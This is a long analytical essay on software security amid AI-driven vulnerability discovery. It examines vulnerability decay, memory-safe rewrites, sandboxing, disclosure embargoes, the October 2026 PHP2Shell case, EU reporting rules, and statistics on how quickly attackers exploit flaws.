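### Does old code become safe by itself?

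Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, and Google's developers had added far more C++ than Rust between 2020 and 2022. Google explains the fall in memory errors by arguing that vulnerabilities decay. People gradually find and fix the bugs in old code, so if new code adds none, the total shrinks. If a vulnerability survives for $\lambda$ years on average, the share left after $t$ years is

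$$e^{-t/\lambda}$$

Vulnerabilities in Android and Chromium last 2.5 years on average, according to Google, which implies that five-year-old code has a vulnerability density 7.4 times lower than new code. Google used this average to simulate a codebase that doubled in size every six years while new development moved to memory-safe languages over ten years. Vulnerabilities fell sharply by the end, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown. Google concluded that not all the old code needed rewriting, and that rewriting becomes less worthwhile as code ages.

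Android's memory errors fell by more than this explanation can account for. They fell 6.2-fold in five years, close to the 7.4-fold drop the formula would give if developers had stopped writing unsafe code completely in 2019. Developers were still writing some unsafe code, so something else must have helped. Google suggests that its work on making the remaining C and C++ safer may have contributed.

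*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) provides broader evidence that vulnerability density falls as code ages. The paper estimated how long 5,436 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects had been in the code before developers fixed them. The average was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years. An exponential curve fitted the lifetimes well, with half of the vulnerabilities fixed within 1,041 days. At that rate of decay, five-year-old code has a vulnerability density 3.4 times lower than new code.

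Alexopoulos and colleagues were less optimistic than Google. They found that the average age of the vulnerabilities developers fixed had been rising by about 43 days a year. They thought it more likely that developers were adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fixed them than that they were catching up with a backlog. Catching up should also have changed the shape of the age distribution, which stayed the same.

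### Did the old bugs of 2026 refute the decay?

In 2026, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old several times as often as the year before. At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that old code becomes safe.

However, the curve describes only vulnerabilities that somebody found and fixed. Suppose new code contains 100 bugs, of which the tools of the time can find 60. At Alexopoulos and colleagues' rate, only about five of those 60 are left after ten years. The records show a fall of more than 90%, yet the code still contains about 45 bugs, including the 40 that nobody could find. When a better tool arrives, people using it report dozens of bugs in the old code.

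The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw fits this pattern. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) recalls adding it in November 1998 to network code that contained a mistake in comparing two numbers. He had been finding network vulnerabilities since 1996. Reports of OpenBSD's oldest bugs halved between 1998 and 2005, but nobody reported this one in that time.

Some old bugs may have been found earlier but not reported. Pesoli and colleagues point out that public records don't cover what people knew privately, and that a bug's age is weak evidence of how dangerous it is or how hard it was to find.

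So the surge is consistent with the decay of the bugs that older tools could find, but it shows that we can't use that decay to estimate how many bugs remain. The advice to write new code safely still holds. Under the exponential curve, about 9% of vulnerabilities are at least ten years old when developers fix them. If that was the share in 2025, the increase of 6 to 9 percentage points that Lbath and colleagues found would raise it to 15 to 18%, and most reports would still concern younger code.

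The advice to leave old code alone is harder to defend. Android's figures run only to November 2025, before the strongest bug-finding models arrived, so its 2026 totals would be a good test of that advice. Google already makes exceptions for old code that handles untrusted data. For example, Chromium's developers have replaced its code for reading PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions.

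### Fix every bug, or remove the whole class?

Alex Gaynor, a security engineer at Anthropic, argued in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* (July 2026) that teams flooded with reports should stop relying on fixing bugs one at a time. His main example is an old web application of a few hundred thousand lines, in which every database query let an attacker insert commands. His team wrote one function that ran queries safely, moved every query to it, and added an automatic check that rejected code that ran queries any other way. This fixed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two, and they stayed fixed.

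Gaynor sees memory-safe languages as the same idea. By his count, this kind of fix suits six of the ten most common causes of vulnerabilities known to be exploited in 2025, including the top three. He accepts that an overloaded team will fix individual bugs more slowly while it does this work, but thinks it will otherwise be overwhelmed by reports. Google (2024) had reached a similar view after years of running OSS-Fuzz, and now concentrates on preventing vulnerabilities.

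Gaynor's example is unusually favourable, because the queries were all alike and a simple text replacement could move many of them. Memory errors in C take many forms, and Android has needed more than six years to get this far.

Others expect AI to clear existing code of nearly all its bugs. Mozilla argued in an April 2026 statement, reproduced by LWN (2026), that attackers have always benefited from bugs that people could find and machines couldn't, and that they would lose this advantage if machines could find all of them cheaply. A Linux developer quoted in a March discussion at LWN (2026) suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, and hoped this meant they were clearing a long backlog. A reader replied that this would work only if new code got the same scrutiny before developers accepted it.

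A small calculation shows why that condition matters. If developers add $n$ bugs a year and a yearly search finds and fixes a fraction $f$ of all those present, the number left after each search settles at

$$\frac{n(1-f)}{f}$$

| | Search finds 50% | Search finds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 new bugs a year | 20 left | 2.2 left |
| 6 new bugs a year, after removing a class | 6 left | 0.7 left |

A sweep works very well if it finds 90% of the bugs and developers can fix them all, but nobody can measure what percentage it finds in a real program. Removing a whole class of bugs helps whether or not the sweep finds most of them, so it's the safer choice for a project that doesn't know how good its sweep is. A sweep can also show which classes to remove, so Gaynor and the optimists agree on more than it seems.

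Lbath and colleagues sketch a scenario in which the surge peaks and then halves every 10 to 24 months. The scenario is based on what happened after people began using fuzzing and security audits, and it is an illustration rather than a forecast.

### Making old C and C++ less dangerous

Projects that keep their C and C++ can still limit what a memory error does. Android does this with its memory manager, Scudo, which surrounds large blocks of memory with gaps that no program may touch. The near-miss in Android's Rust code was an out-of-bounds write in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images, and it would have hit one of these gaps and crashed the program. Vander Stoep says this made the bug impossible to exploit. Scudo is Android's default, but Google was still working with phone makers to make it mandatory.

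Such protections usually make programs slower, and attackers have found ways around many of them. Google regards them as useful but no substitute for safe code.

A sandbox limits the damage after an attack succeeds. The photo library could run in a separate process that can't open files or use the network, so an attacker who exploited it with a harmful image would control a process containing only that image. Firefox does this with websites, so attackers usually need a second flaw to get out of the restricted process.

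AI systems can also find sandbox escapes. Several of the 12 bug reports Mozilla published were escapes, including one from the separate sandbox Firefox uses for third-party libraries. In another report, a hijacked website process could send a wallpaper image to the browser's privileged process to decode. An attacker would also have needed a flaw in the image decoder to benefit from this. Such a flaw is much less likely if the decoder is written in Rust, so safe languages complement sandboxes.

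Some objects in the browser's privileged process inherit their behaviour from shared objects, and one type of escape worked by altering those shared objects. Mozilla blocked it by making them unchangeable by default. Mythos Preview tried this type of escape without success, which is good evidence that the change worked, because the same model found other escapes from the same browser.

Chrome runs each website in its own process, a design called Site Isolation. According to Lbath and colleagues, reports of bugs that let one site access another's data fell from nine to two in six months. The numbers are small, but the design covers 94 such bugs reported between 2014 and 2018.

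Developers can also remove code that few people use. In one study, leaving out features a given machine didn't need cut the amount of Linux kernel code that attackers could reach by 50 to 85%. In OpenSSH, a remote-login program, an AI company's model helped remove a fifth of the code that strangers could reach before logging in. Removing code suits small projects better than sandboxing, which requires developers to design barriers for each component separately.

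### What do safe languages leave behind?

Mosk finds that memory errors made up 17.3% of all CVE records published between January 2024 and September 2026. The figure was 36.3% for the large American technology companies with early access to Mythos Preview, because they write operating systems, browsers and network software largely in C and C++. Before April 2026, about a third of the records that involved neither these companies nor Chinese firms came from three organisations that specialise in WordPress plugins and small web applications. Most of the flaws in these three organisations' records let an attacker enter text that the software treats as a command.

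WordPress is written in PHP, a memory-safe language, but that didn't protect it in July 2026. Java's memory safety didn't prevent Log4Shell either. Programs in safe languages can still lack permission checks, use weak cryptography or run commands hidden in ordinary text. They also usually run on top of C code, such as the operating system or the PHP interpreter.

Automated tools can also confirm some of these flaws. For years, scanners have found hidden-command flaws by sending specially made input and checking the result.

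Rust programs can switch off some of the compiler's checks in blocks marked as unsafe, for example to talk to hardware or to C code. About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. Those lines would contain about 200 memory errors at the density of Google's historical C and C++, and about nine at Firefox's density. Google had found one. Unsafe blocks keep most of Rust's other checks, and reviewers know where to look, so they are probably much less dangerous than their name suggests.

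### Can AI translate the old code?

AI could change these economics by rewriting old C in Rust. Lbath and colleagues found no published translation into safe Rust longer than a few thousand lines. The two studies they cite are from 2024 and 2025, so today's models can probably translate more, but that doesn't show they could translate a browser with millions of lines.

The photo library might be small enough to translate. The translation would have to treat every valid image as the original did, even in odd cases that other programs rely on. In 1Password's test of AI-written patches, a fifth of the patches fixed the vulnerability but changed how the program behaved, and a model would have many more chances to do that in a translation. Good tests would catch some of these changes, but old C libraries often have few.

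A model could instead leave the C code in place and prove properties of it. Anthropic reported mathematical proofs that 239 entry points in 123 libraries can't crash on inputs up to a certain size. The proofs don't cover larger inputs, and only Anthropic has reported the result.

The maintainers would also need to know Rust well enough to review the new library and fix its bugs for years. If they know only C, a translation could remove most of the memory errors but leave nobody able to maintain the code. Downstream software that copied the old version would keep the old bugs until somebody replaced the copy. A project with little time would do better to start with the code that reads untrusted files, as Chromium did, because attackers can reach memory errors there most easily.

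## Do secrecy and disclosure rules still protect users?

Rewriting the photo library in Rust could take years, and people will keep finding bugs in the old code in the meantime. Each finder has to decide whom to tell and when. Coordinated disclosure relies on secrecy and a deadline. Secrecy protects users who have no fix to install, but only until someone else finds the bug. It also takes pressure off the maintainers, because users can't complain about a flaw they don't know about. The finder therefore needs a deadline to restore that pressure.

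Lbath and colleagues point out that this arrangement depends on discoveries being rare. A bug that is hard to find will probably stay secret for three months, but it may not stay secret for even three weeks if several people are running similar AI tools on the same code.

### Do deadlines make fixes arrive sooner?

Most large organizations that look for vulnerabilities give a software's maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Google's Project Zero publishes after 90 days if there is no fix. If the maker meets the deadline, Project Zero waits until 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to update. Anthropic also gives maintainers 90 days, and may wait another 45 before publishing details. OpenAI's June 2025 policy for flaws the company finds in other people's software set no fixed deadline. OpenAI expected AI to find more bugs, and more complicated ones,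 that would take longer to fix properly.

In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial of announcing its reports early. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. This warns companies downstream that a fix is coming, which might have helped in 2022, when phone manufacturers were slow to adopt Arm's finished fixes for its graphics driver.

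Economists have reason to expect software makers to patch too slowly, because a maker pays for the fix while its customers bear most of the cost of a break-in. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modeled this mathematically in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* and found that a public body could speed up patching by shortening the period of secrecy. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied real vulnerabilities from the early 2000s in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They found that once a flaw became public, its maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day.

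That result supports deadlines only indirectly, because it measures the effect of publication, whereas a deadline works by threatening publication. The Zero Day Initiative's figures also suggest that deadlines work, since its median fix arrives just before its 120-day limit. But a deadline can only make people reassign time they have. The photo library's two volunteers have ten hours a week for security reports whether the finder allows them 90 days or 30.

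### How much does a collision weaken an embargo?

Suppose other people find a given bug at a steady rate, on average once every $m$ days. The chance that at least one of them finds it during an embargo of $d$ days is

$$1 - e^{-d/m}$$

| Average time until somebody else finds the bug | 90-day embargo | 14-day embargo | 2-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 years (RAND's 5.7% a year) | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
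| 1 year | 22% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 30 days | 95% | 37% | 6% |

At the rediscovery rate RAND estimated, a 90-day embargo almost always ends before anyone else finds the bug. If a new finder came along every month on average, someone else would almost always find it during the embargo, although some of those finders would be other defenders.

A failed embargo can still be better than no embargo. Suppose the fix needs some more days of work. If the maintainers stay silent, attackers have the bug for a fraction $q$ of that time and do damage $h$ per day while they have it. If the maintainers publish, many more attackers have it at once and would do damage $H$ per day, but a fraction $w$ of that damage never happens because users act on the warning, for instance by turning off the affected feature. Silence is better if

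$$q\,h < (1-w)\,H$$

If the few attackers who know about a secret bug do a tenth as much damage as the many who would exploit it after publication, publishing it protects users better than secrecy only if the warning would prevent more than 90% of the damage the larger group would otherwise do. This holds even if the few have known about the bug since the first day. I would not rely much on the one-tenth figure, because attackers with a secret exploit may save it for the most valuable targets.

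By this reasoning, if different people often find the same bugs independently, that is mainly a reason to finish fixes sooner. It is also a reason to publish before a fix exists if most users can act on a warning, or if the bug is so minor that secrecy would do more harm than disclosure.

### PHP in October 2026

PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. In October 2026 its developers released fixes for two related vulnerabilities, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an anonymous attacker take over a server. The embargo lasted ten weeks and failed in several ways during its last few days.

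The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the flaws back to 2024, when a developer noticed signs of it while fixing something else. Nobody yet knew how to exploit it. Every fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted over many months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure".

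The security firm Calif then began an audit of PHP through Patch the Planet, the OpenAI-backed programme:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August | Calif reports a way to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reports the same underlying flaw |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz reports further ways to attack it |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
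| 17 October | An attacker tries an exploit on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October | The CVE numbers and some details spread online |
| 21 October, from about 2:00 GMT | More attempts reach Amazon's decoys |
| 21 October, 14:00 GMT | Scheduled time of the public release |

Three organisations reported the same underlying flaw within 13 days. Calif and OpenAI were both examining PHP around the start of the same programme, so the three weren't a random sample of searchers. But a criminal choosing a target would also have good reason to pick PHP. If defenders duplicate each other's finds this often in such prominent software, attackers probably duplicate them more often than the old estimates imply.

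Amazon's evidence that attackers knew early comes from MadPot, a network of decoy servers. Moses, on Amazon's security blog, dates the first attempt to 17 October, when the flaws were still under embargo, and says it came through a commercial anonymity service. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, adds that Amazon couldn't tell how this attacker knew about the flaws. It was also unclear whether the early exploits would have worked against real websites.

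The attacker may have found the flaw independently, or somebody inside the embargo may have leaked it. Other projects would have reason to shorten their embargoes in the first case and to tell fewer people in the second. One attempt isn't enough to tell which happened, but the timing fits a leak slightly better, because an independent finder could have found the flaw at any point in the ten weeks and this attempt came in the last few days, when many people already knew.

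The circle of people who knew was large because PHP's developers publish source code, and most people install PHP from somebody else. Volker Dusch, who works on security for the PHP Foundation, describes the preparations in the interview *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). The fix had to go through Linux distributions such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, and through the ready-made server images that many companies use. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large hosting companies. Cloudflare and similar firms prepared filters to protect sites that would be slow to update. The team also helped coordinate backports of the fix to versions that PHP no longer supports.

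Several of the insiders then made mistakes. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the Foundation complained that Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working, and that copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it. The Foundation moved the release forward by a day, but couldn't release immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix. Chainguard, a company that had received the fix early, published repaired server images more than six hours before everyone else. Attackers could compare those images with the old ones while most PHP users were still waiting for the fix. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions.

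Cloudflare's chief executive counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and then millions. This is the jump from $h$ to $H$, although the number of attempts doesn't measure damage. Some organisations, including French public bodies and the University of Vienna, took their sites offline until they could patch them.

The damage was smaller than many people feared. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that by 30 October a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted". But some attacks did succeed, and *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government.

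I think the embargo was worth having. If Calif had published on 11 August, attackers would have had 71 days before any fix existed, in software that most websites can't simply turn off. With the embargo, the first known attempt came four days before the fix, and the filters and packages were ready the day the fix came out. The earlier delay is harder to defend. PHP's team knew of the problem for about two years without agreeing on a fix, then finished one in ten weeks once outsiders showed that an attacker could take over a server. The working exploit probably did more to change the team's priorities than any deadline, but a deadline in 2024 might at least have forced a decision.

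The release did less for people running old versions. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer get official updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

### Is a rumour enough?

A rough idea of an undisclosed security problem may be enough for an attacker to find an exploit, even without a leaked exploit or fix. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. He reports that his own AI agents found an exploit when given such a rough idea, and that he could have used it well before the public patch.

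He also saw signs that somebody was watching. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that he shared a patch for discussion and, within about ten minutes, his website began receiving requests that tested for that type of flaw. He thinks a release within a week or two used to be reasonable.

Both observations are anecdotes. Madhavapeddy is an expert on this code, so his rough idea may have been better than a stranger's. To measure how much the hint helped, he would need to run the same agents without it, because they might have found the bug anyway. Websites also receive automated probes all the time, so some of the probes that arrived after ten minutes may have been unrelated to the patch.

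The PHP leak is a partial counterexample. The Foundation saw several supposed exploits circulate on the evening of 20 October but found none that worked. Dusch checked some of the screenshots on social media and found that several of the attacks worked only against a specially modified server. But attackers were sending exploit attempts to Amazon's decoys about 11 hours after the CVE numbers began to spread. The rumour seems to have prompted many people to start searching, but not all of them had a working attack that night.

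If hints are this useful, maintainers have to be careful about more than the code. An attacker can learn where to point an agent from an unexplained emergency meeting, a reserved CVE number or a researcher's boast. Project Zero's early announcements reveal less than Madhavapeddy told his agents, because they name the product but not the kind of flaw. The name gives attackers almost no help with a product as large as Windows or Chrome, but it may be most of the hint they need for a library of a few thousand lines.

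### Should AI-found bugs be public from the start?

The Linux kernel project treats AI-found bugs as public, on the assumption that anyone with the same tool can find them too. If so, an embargo slows down maintainers and gives users little protection. Public reports also let researchers see which bugs others have already reported, and let developers who know the affected code start work without waiting for a small security team to contact them.

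The rule is weak because it sorts bugs by how people found them. "Anyone could find this" fairly describes a bug that an ordinary model spots in an hour, but not one that took a restricted model a thousand attempts. The calculation above also suggests that a serious flaw can be worth keeping secret even after a collision. The rule suits the kernel better than most projects because the kernel has many developers who can respond quickly and many of its bugs are minor. A two-person library would get the same publicity without the extra developers to respond to it.

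curl sorts reports by severity instead. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that from 26 October, people must report Low and Medium vulnerabilities on the project's public tracker, while High and Critical ones stay private. Researchers who aren't sure can still report privately and ask. The team had been able to place more than 90% of recent submissions below High quickly, so secrecy now covers only a small fraction of them.

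Stenberg describes the change as a way to survive the flood of reports. He doesn't expect it to reduce the work per report, but hopes more people will share that work. His other reason is security. Whenever curl announces fixes, researchers use AI to search them for omissions and for similar mistakes nearby, and he would like them to do this before the release. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely.

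Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws. A researcher might also post a serious flaw publicly by mistake. Stenberg considers this unlikely because researchers almost never understate a problem, and the severity ratings from Anthropic's scans support his view. I think a bigger risk is that attackers combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which rating each flaw separately can miss. "Medium" is also curl's judgment about typical use, so a flaw with that rating could be more dangerous in an unusual product built on curl.

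Sorting by severity suits a project with experienced people who can rate a report in minutes. It would suit the photo library less well until its maintainers gained that experience, though they could ask the finder or an outside firm to help rate reports. PHP made a similar choice days after its emergency release. *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the third flaw needed a very unlikely combination of settings. The Foundation announced the flaw publicly and left the fix for a routine release. Users could protect themselves by changing one setting, so $w$ was close to 1 for anyone who read the advisory.

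### Can a project hide its fixes?

Some developers publish a security fix in public code but disguise its purpose. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, recalls that Linux kernel developers for years published security fixes with harmless-looking descriptions and no advisory. Other projects hid the important lines among renamed variables and moved code. People have limited patience for searching through such changes, so the disguise gave users some time to update.

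Keeping vulnerability details secret protects users less now because a language model can read thousands of changed lines without getting tired. PentesterLab describes two cases from July 2026, WordPress and the Java library Fastjson, in which people built working exploits before the original researchers had published the details. PentesterLab still sees some promise in misdirection, such as shipping a security fix as a speed improvement, but GLM-5.3 picked out Mozilla's disguised Firefox fixes in Epoch AI's experiment.

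Hiding the security purpose of a fix also hides it from the people who need to copy the fix. Phone makers missed the Binder fix for 19 months partly because it was not described as a security fix. Quiet fixes therefore suit browsers and other programs whose makers send updates straight to users within days, but they are a bad choice for a library, whose users depend on outside developers noticing the fix.

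A shorter embargo avoids that problem because it ends with a clear announcement. The kernel's security team has long limited the wait after a fix is ready to about seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and the private mailing list for Linux distributions allows at most 14. In the table above, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 14 reduces the chance of a collision from 22% to 4% when a new finder turns up once a year on average.

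The difficulty is writing a good fix in the time available. PHP's developers had to find every place where the same mistake occurred, and missing one would have meant another emergency release. Dusch credits three developers, all paid full time by the Foundation, who worked days and nights on the fix. A two-week limit would probably have produced a worse fix, or none. A short embargo works for a hosted service, or for a program with paid staff and automatic updates. For software like PHP, it would be better to shorten the period after the fix is ready, when extra time mainly helps the slowest distributor and any additional recipient could leak the fix.

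Some projects could avoid the trade-off by publishing a defence before the fix, such as Cloudflare's filters for PHP. According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy proposes this, along with developing fixes privately and releasing continuously. Such filters protect only sites behind a service like Cloudflare, and attackers may study them for hints, but the sites' owners don't have to do anything to be protected.

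Any embargo also needs a rule for ending early when attacks begin, and that rule works only if somebody notices the attacks. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. Amazon noticed the PHP attempt because the attacker happened to hit a decoy.

### Does hiding the source code help?

A project could try to prevent collisions by hiding its code from everyone outside. In 2002 the security researcher Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that this should make no difference under ideal conditions. Suppose a program has many bugs, and after $t$ hours of testing an attacker finds new ones at a rate of $K/t$ per hour. Now hide the source, and suppose this makes everyone $\lambda$ times slower. The testers have done the equivalent of only $t/\lambda$ hours, so the remaining bugs are $\lambda$ times easier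 to hit. But the attacker also works $\lambda$ times more slowly, and finds bugs at a rate of

$$\frac{K}{t/\lambda} \cdot \frac{1}{\lambda} = \frac{K}{t}$$

which is the same as before. Anderson presented this as a starting point, and thought the interesting question was how real systems depart from it.

The most obvious departure is that the owner of closed software still has the source. Hiding it slows down attackers and outside helpers but not the owner's staff. Outside helpers may also give up altogether. The fuzzing formula from earlier, in which attackers alone hold about $b \cdot \log_2(1 + A/D)$ bugs, can show how much this matters. In this table each doubling of effort finds one more bug ($b = 1$), attackers put in 20 units of effort, and outside helpers leave when the source closes:

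| Project | Open source | Closed, attackers 10 times slower | Closed, attackers 2 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company: 100 units from staff, 20 from helpers | 0.22 bugs | 0.03 bugs | 0.14 bugs |
| A volunteer project: 2 units from maintainers, 100 from helpers | 0.26 bugs | 1.0 bug | 2.6 bugs |

Closing the source helps the company but hurts the volunteer project, even when it slows attackers tenfold. The numbers are invented, but closing the source hurts a project exactly when it cuts defenders' effort by a larger share than attackers' effort.

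Closing code that used to be open helps even less, because anyone may have kept a copy. Attackers can keep searching the old version, and any flaws they find will remain exploitable until someone changes that part of the program. Willison (2026) describes how Britain's National Health Service decided in the spring to close access to its open-source repositories after receiving vulnerability reports through Project Glasswing. Willison called the decision "poorly considered", and the Government Digital Service joined the debate with a publication on AI and open code in the public sector. Closing the repositories can protect code the NHS writes from now on, but fixing the reported flaws would do more to protect its existing code.

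The tenfold slowdown in the table is probably also shrinking towards the twofold one. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expected attackers to concentrate on open-source code at first, but believed AI would soon find flaws from a copy of the finished product. The best evidence so far is Anthropic's Windows experiment, which supports only part of this prediction because the model was given a fix to study. That is easier than finding an unknown flaw in a compiled program.

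Secrecy protects users much better when outsiders never get a copy of the software. Schneier makes this point about custom software written for a single organisation. It also applies to a company's online services, where an attacker can send requests to the program but can't examine its code.

### What must companies report in Europe?

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has put legal deadlines on part of this process. They apply to manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU, including products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must:

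- send an early warning within 24 hours
- send a fuller notification within 72 hours
- send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy

These reports go through a single platform to a national incident-response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and how to protect themselves. Similar rules cover severe security incidents.

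The duty to report begins only when a flaw is exploited, so a company can still keep an unexploited flaw under a normal embargo. The Act sets no 90-day limit for fixing one. Volunteers who give their code away without doing business with it have no duty to report. If attackers exploited the photo library's bug, its two maintainers would not have to report it, but a company selling a photo editor that contains the library would have to report once it knew about attacks on the editor.

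Early reporting could help companies that use the same component prepare before attacks reach them. It also lets more people know about a dangerous flaw while users may still have no fix, and the PHP embargo showed how easily a secret leaks when many people share it. The national team that receives a report can delay passing it on for security reasons, which limits both the risk and the benefit.

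Most of the Act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component will then have to report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. It will also have to provide security updates for the product's expected lifetime, normally at least five years. A new digital picture frame, for example, would get these updates if its maker stays in business.

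## Do attack records show attackers gaining?

If automated discovery has helped attackers more than defenders, attackers should be exploiting more vulnerabilities, or exploiting them sooner. In laboratory tests, models now turn public fixes into exploits within hours. Records of real attacks up to mid-2026 show little sign that attackers are exploiting vulnerabilities sooner. Reports of AI-run attacks have become more common since September, but most of these attacks use flaws that already have a fix.

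### What gets into CISA's catalogue?

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that it knows attackers have exploited. According to Lbath and colleagues, it adds a CVE once it has reliable evidence of an attack. An entry's date is when CISA listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack. The number of entries also doesn't reflect the number of victims. The PaperCut campaign hit at least 395 organisations but appears as two entries, the same as if attackers had used each flaw once.

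Many exploited flaws never make it onto CISA's list. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines as decoys, and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers used 61 newly exploited flaws against them in the first half of the year. CISA had listed only 12 of those. VulnCheck's own list gained 495 flaws in the same period, and CISA was the first to report an attack for just 19. VulnCheck sells this kind of data, so it has a reason to point out the gaps, but its decoys are good evidence that attackers had exploits for flaws CISA hadn't listed.

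Some attacks leave few records. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) notes that spies target routers and similar network devices, which usually lack the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers.

### Has the time to attack changed?

Lbath and colleagues measured the time from CVE record to CISA listing for flaws listed within 90 days. The yearly median was 2 to 5 days from 2022 to 2026. Each year, CISA listed 24 to 30% of these flaws on or before the day of the record, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the record in 2026, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

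The 2026 figures cover only records published up to mid-July, because Lbath and colleagues required at least 104 days of follow-up. The figures therefore leave out the PaperCut and PHP attacks and everything since the open-weight GLM-5.3 came out in August.

The 90-day limit makes recent years comparable with earlier ones, but it can hide a speed-up. Suppose five flaws reach the catalogue after 1, 2, 4, 30 and 200 days. The limit excludes the last one, so the median is three days. If AI cuts the 200 days to 60, attackers have gained, yet the median rises to four days because the slow flaw now counts. A median of a few days also can't fall by much.

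VulnCheck's list includes flaws of any age. It uses the date of the first evidence of an attack, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the counts:

| First evidence of an attack | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of the CVE record | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
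| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The share in the top row was 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so the 2026 figure looks like a return to normal after a high year. The median fell from 120 days to 80, mostly because flaws more than a year old made up a smaller share of the list.

Six months of 2026 had nearly as many attacks in the first month after the record as all of 2025. Attacks built from public fixes would be counted in this group. But the combined share of the top two rows barely changed, from 38% to 39%, so some of the increase may come from issuers publishing records sooner. That would move a flaw from the first row to the second even if the timing of the attack stayed the same.

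### What does an average of minus seven days mean?

Figures from Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, look far more alarming. In 2018 and 2019, the first known attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after its patch. That average had dropped to five days by 2023 and to an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that the attack came before the patch. Most of the fall happened by 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software, so AI can't explain that part.

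Google Cloud takes the average of −7 days as a sign that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. An average can't establish that by itself. If attackers exploit two flaws 75 days before the patch and eight flaws ten days after it, the average is −7 days, even though 80% of the flaws had a patch when the attacks began. A few long, secret campaigns can pull the average below zero, and so can investigators getting better at finding old break-ins.

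Different groups can also exploit the same flaw before and after it is patched. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups exploited before the patch and three more exploited after it. A measure based on the first attack doesn't count the three later groups, though faster patching could have stopped them.

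The three series measure different things:

| Series | Start | End | Flaws included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's catalogue, analysed by Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | CISA's listing | Listed within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days, no trend |
| VulnCheck | CVE record | First evidence of an attack | Any age | Median down from 120 to 80 days |
| Mandiant | Patch | First observed attack | Seen by its investigators and analysts | Average down from 63 to −7 days |

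Suppose attackers start using the photo library's bug ten days before the fix, the maintainers publish the fix and the CVE record together, and CISA lists the bug three days later. The three sources would correctly record this bug in different ways: Mandiant would count −10 days, VulnCheck would put it in its top row, and the CISA series would show three days.

The samples also differ. Mandiant (2026) bases its report on its own investigations of targeted attacks, where skilled groups with secret exploits are probably overrepresented. VulnCheck picks up many attacks on small web add-ons that Mandiant's clients may never use.

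### Are the AI-run attacks using new flaws?

The number of exploited flaws has grown more clearly than the speed of exploitation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The group counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*), which is two-thirds more per month. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts the growth at almost 100%, presumably by comparing different periods. VulnCheck's broader list grew by only 10% from one half-year to the next.

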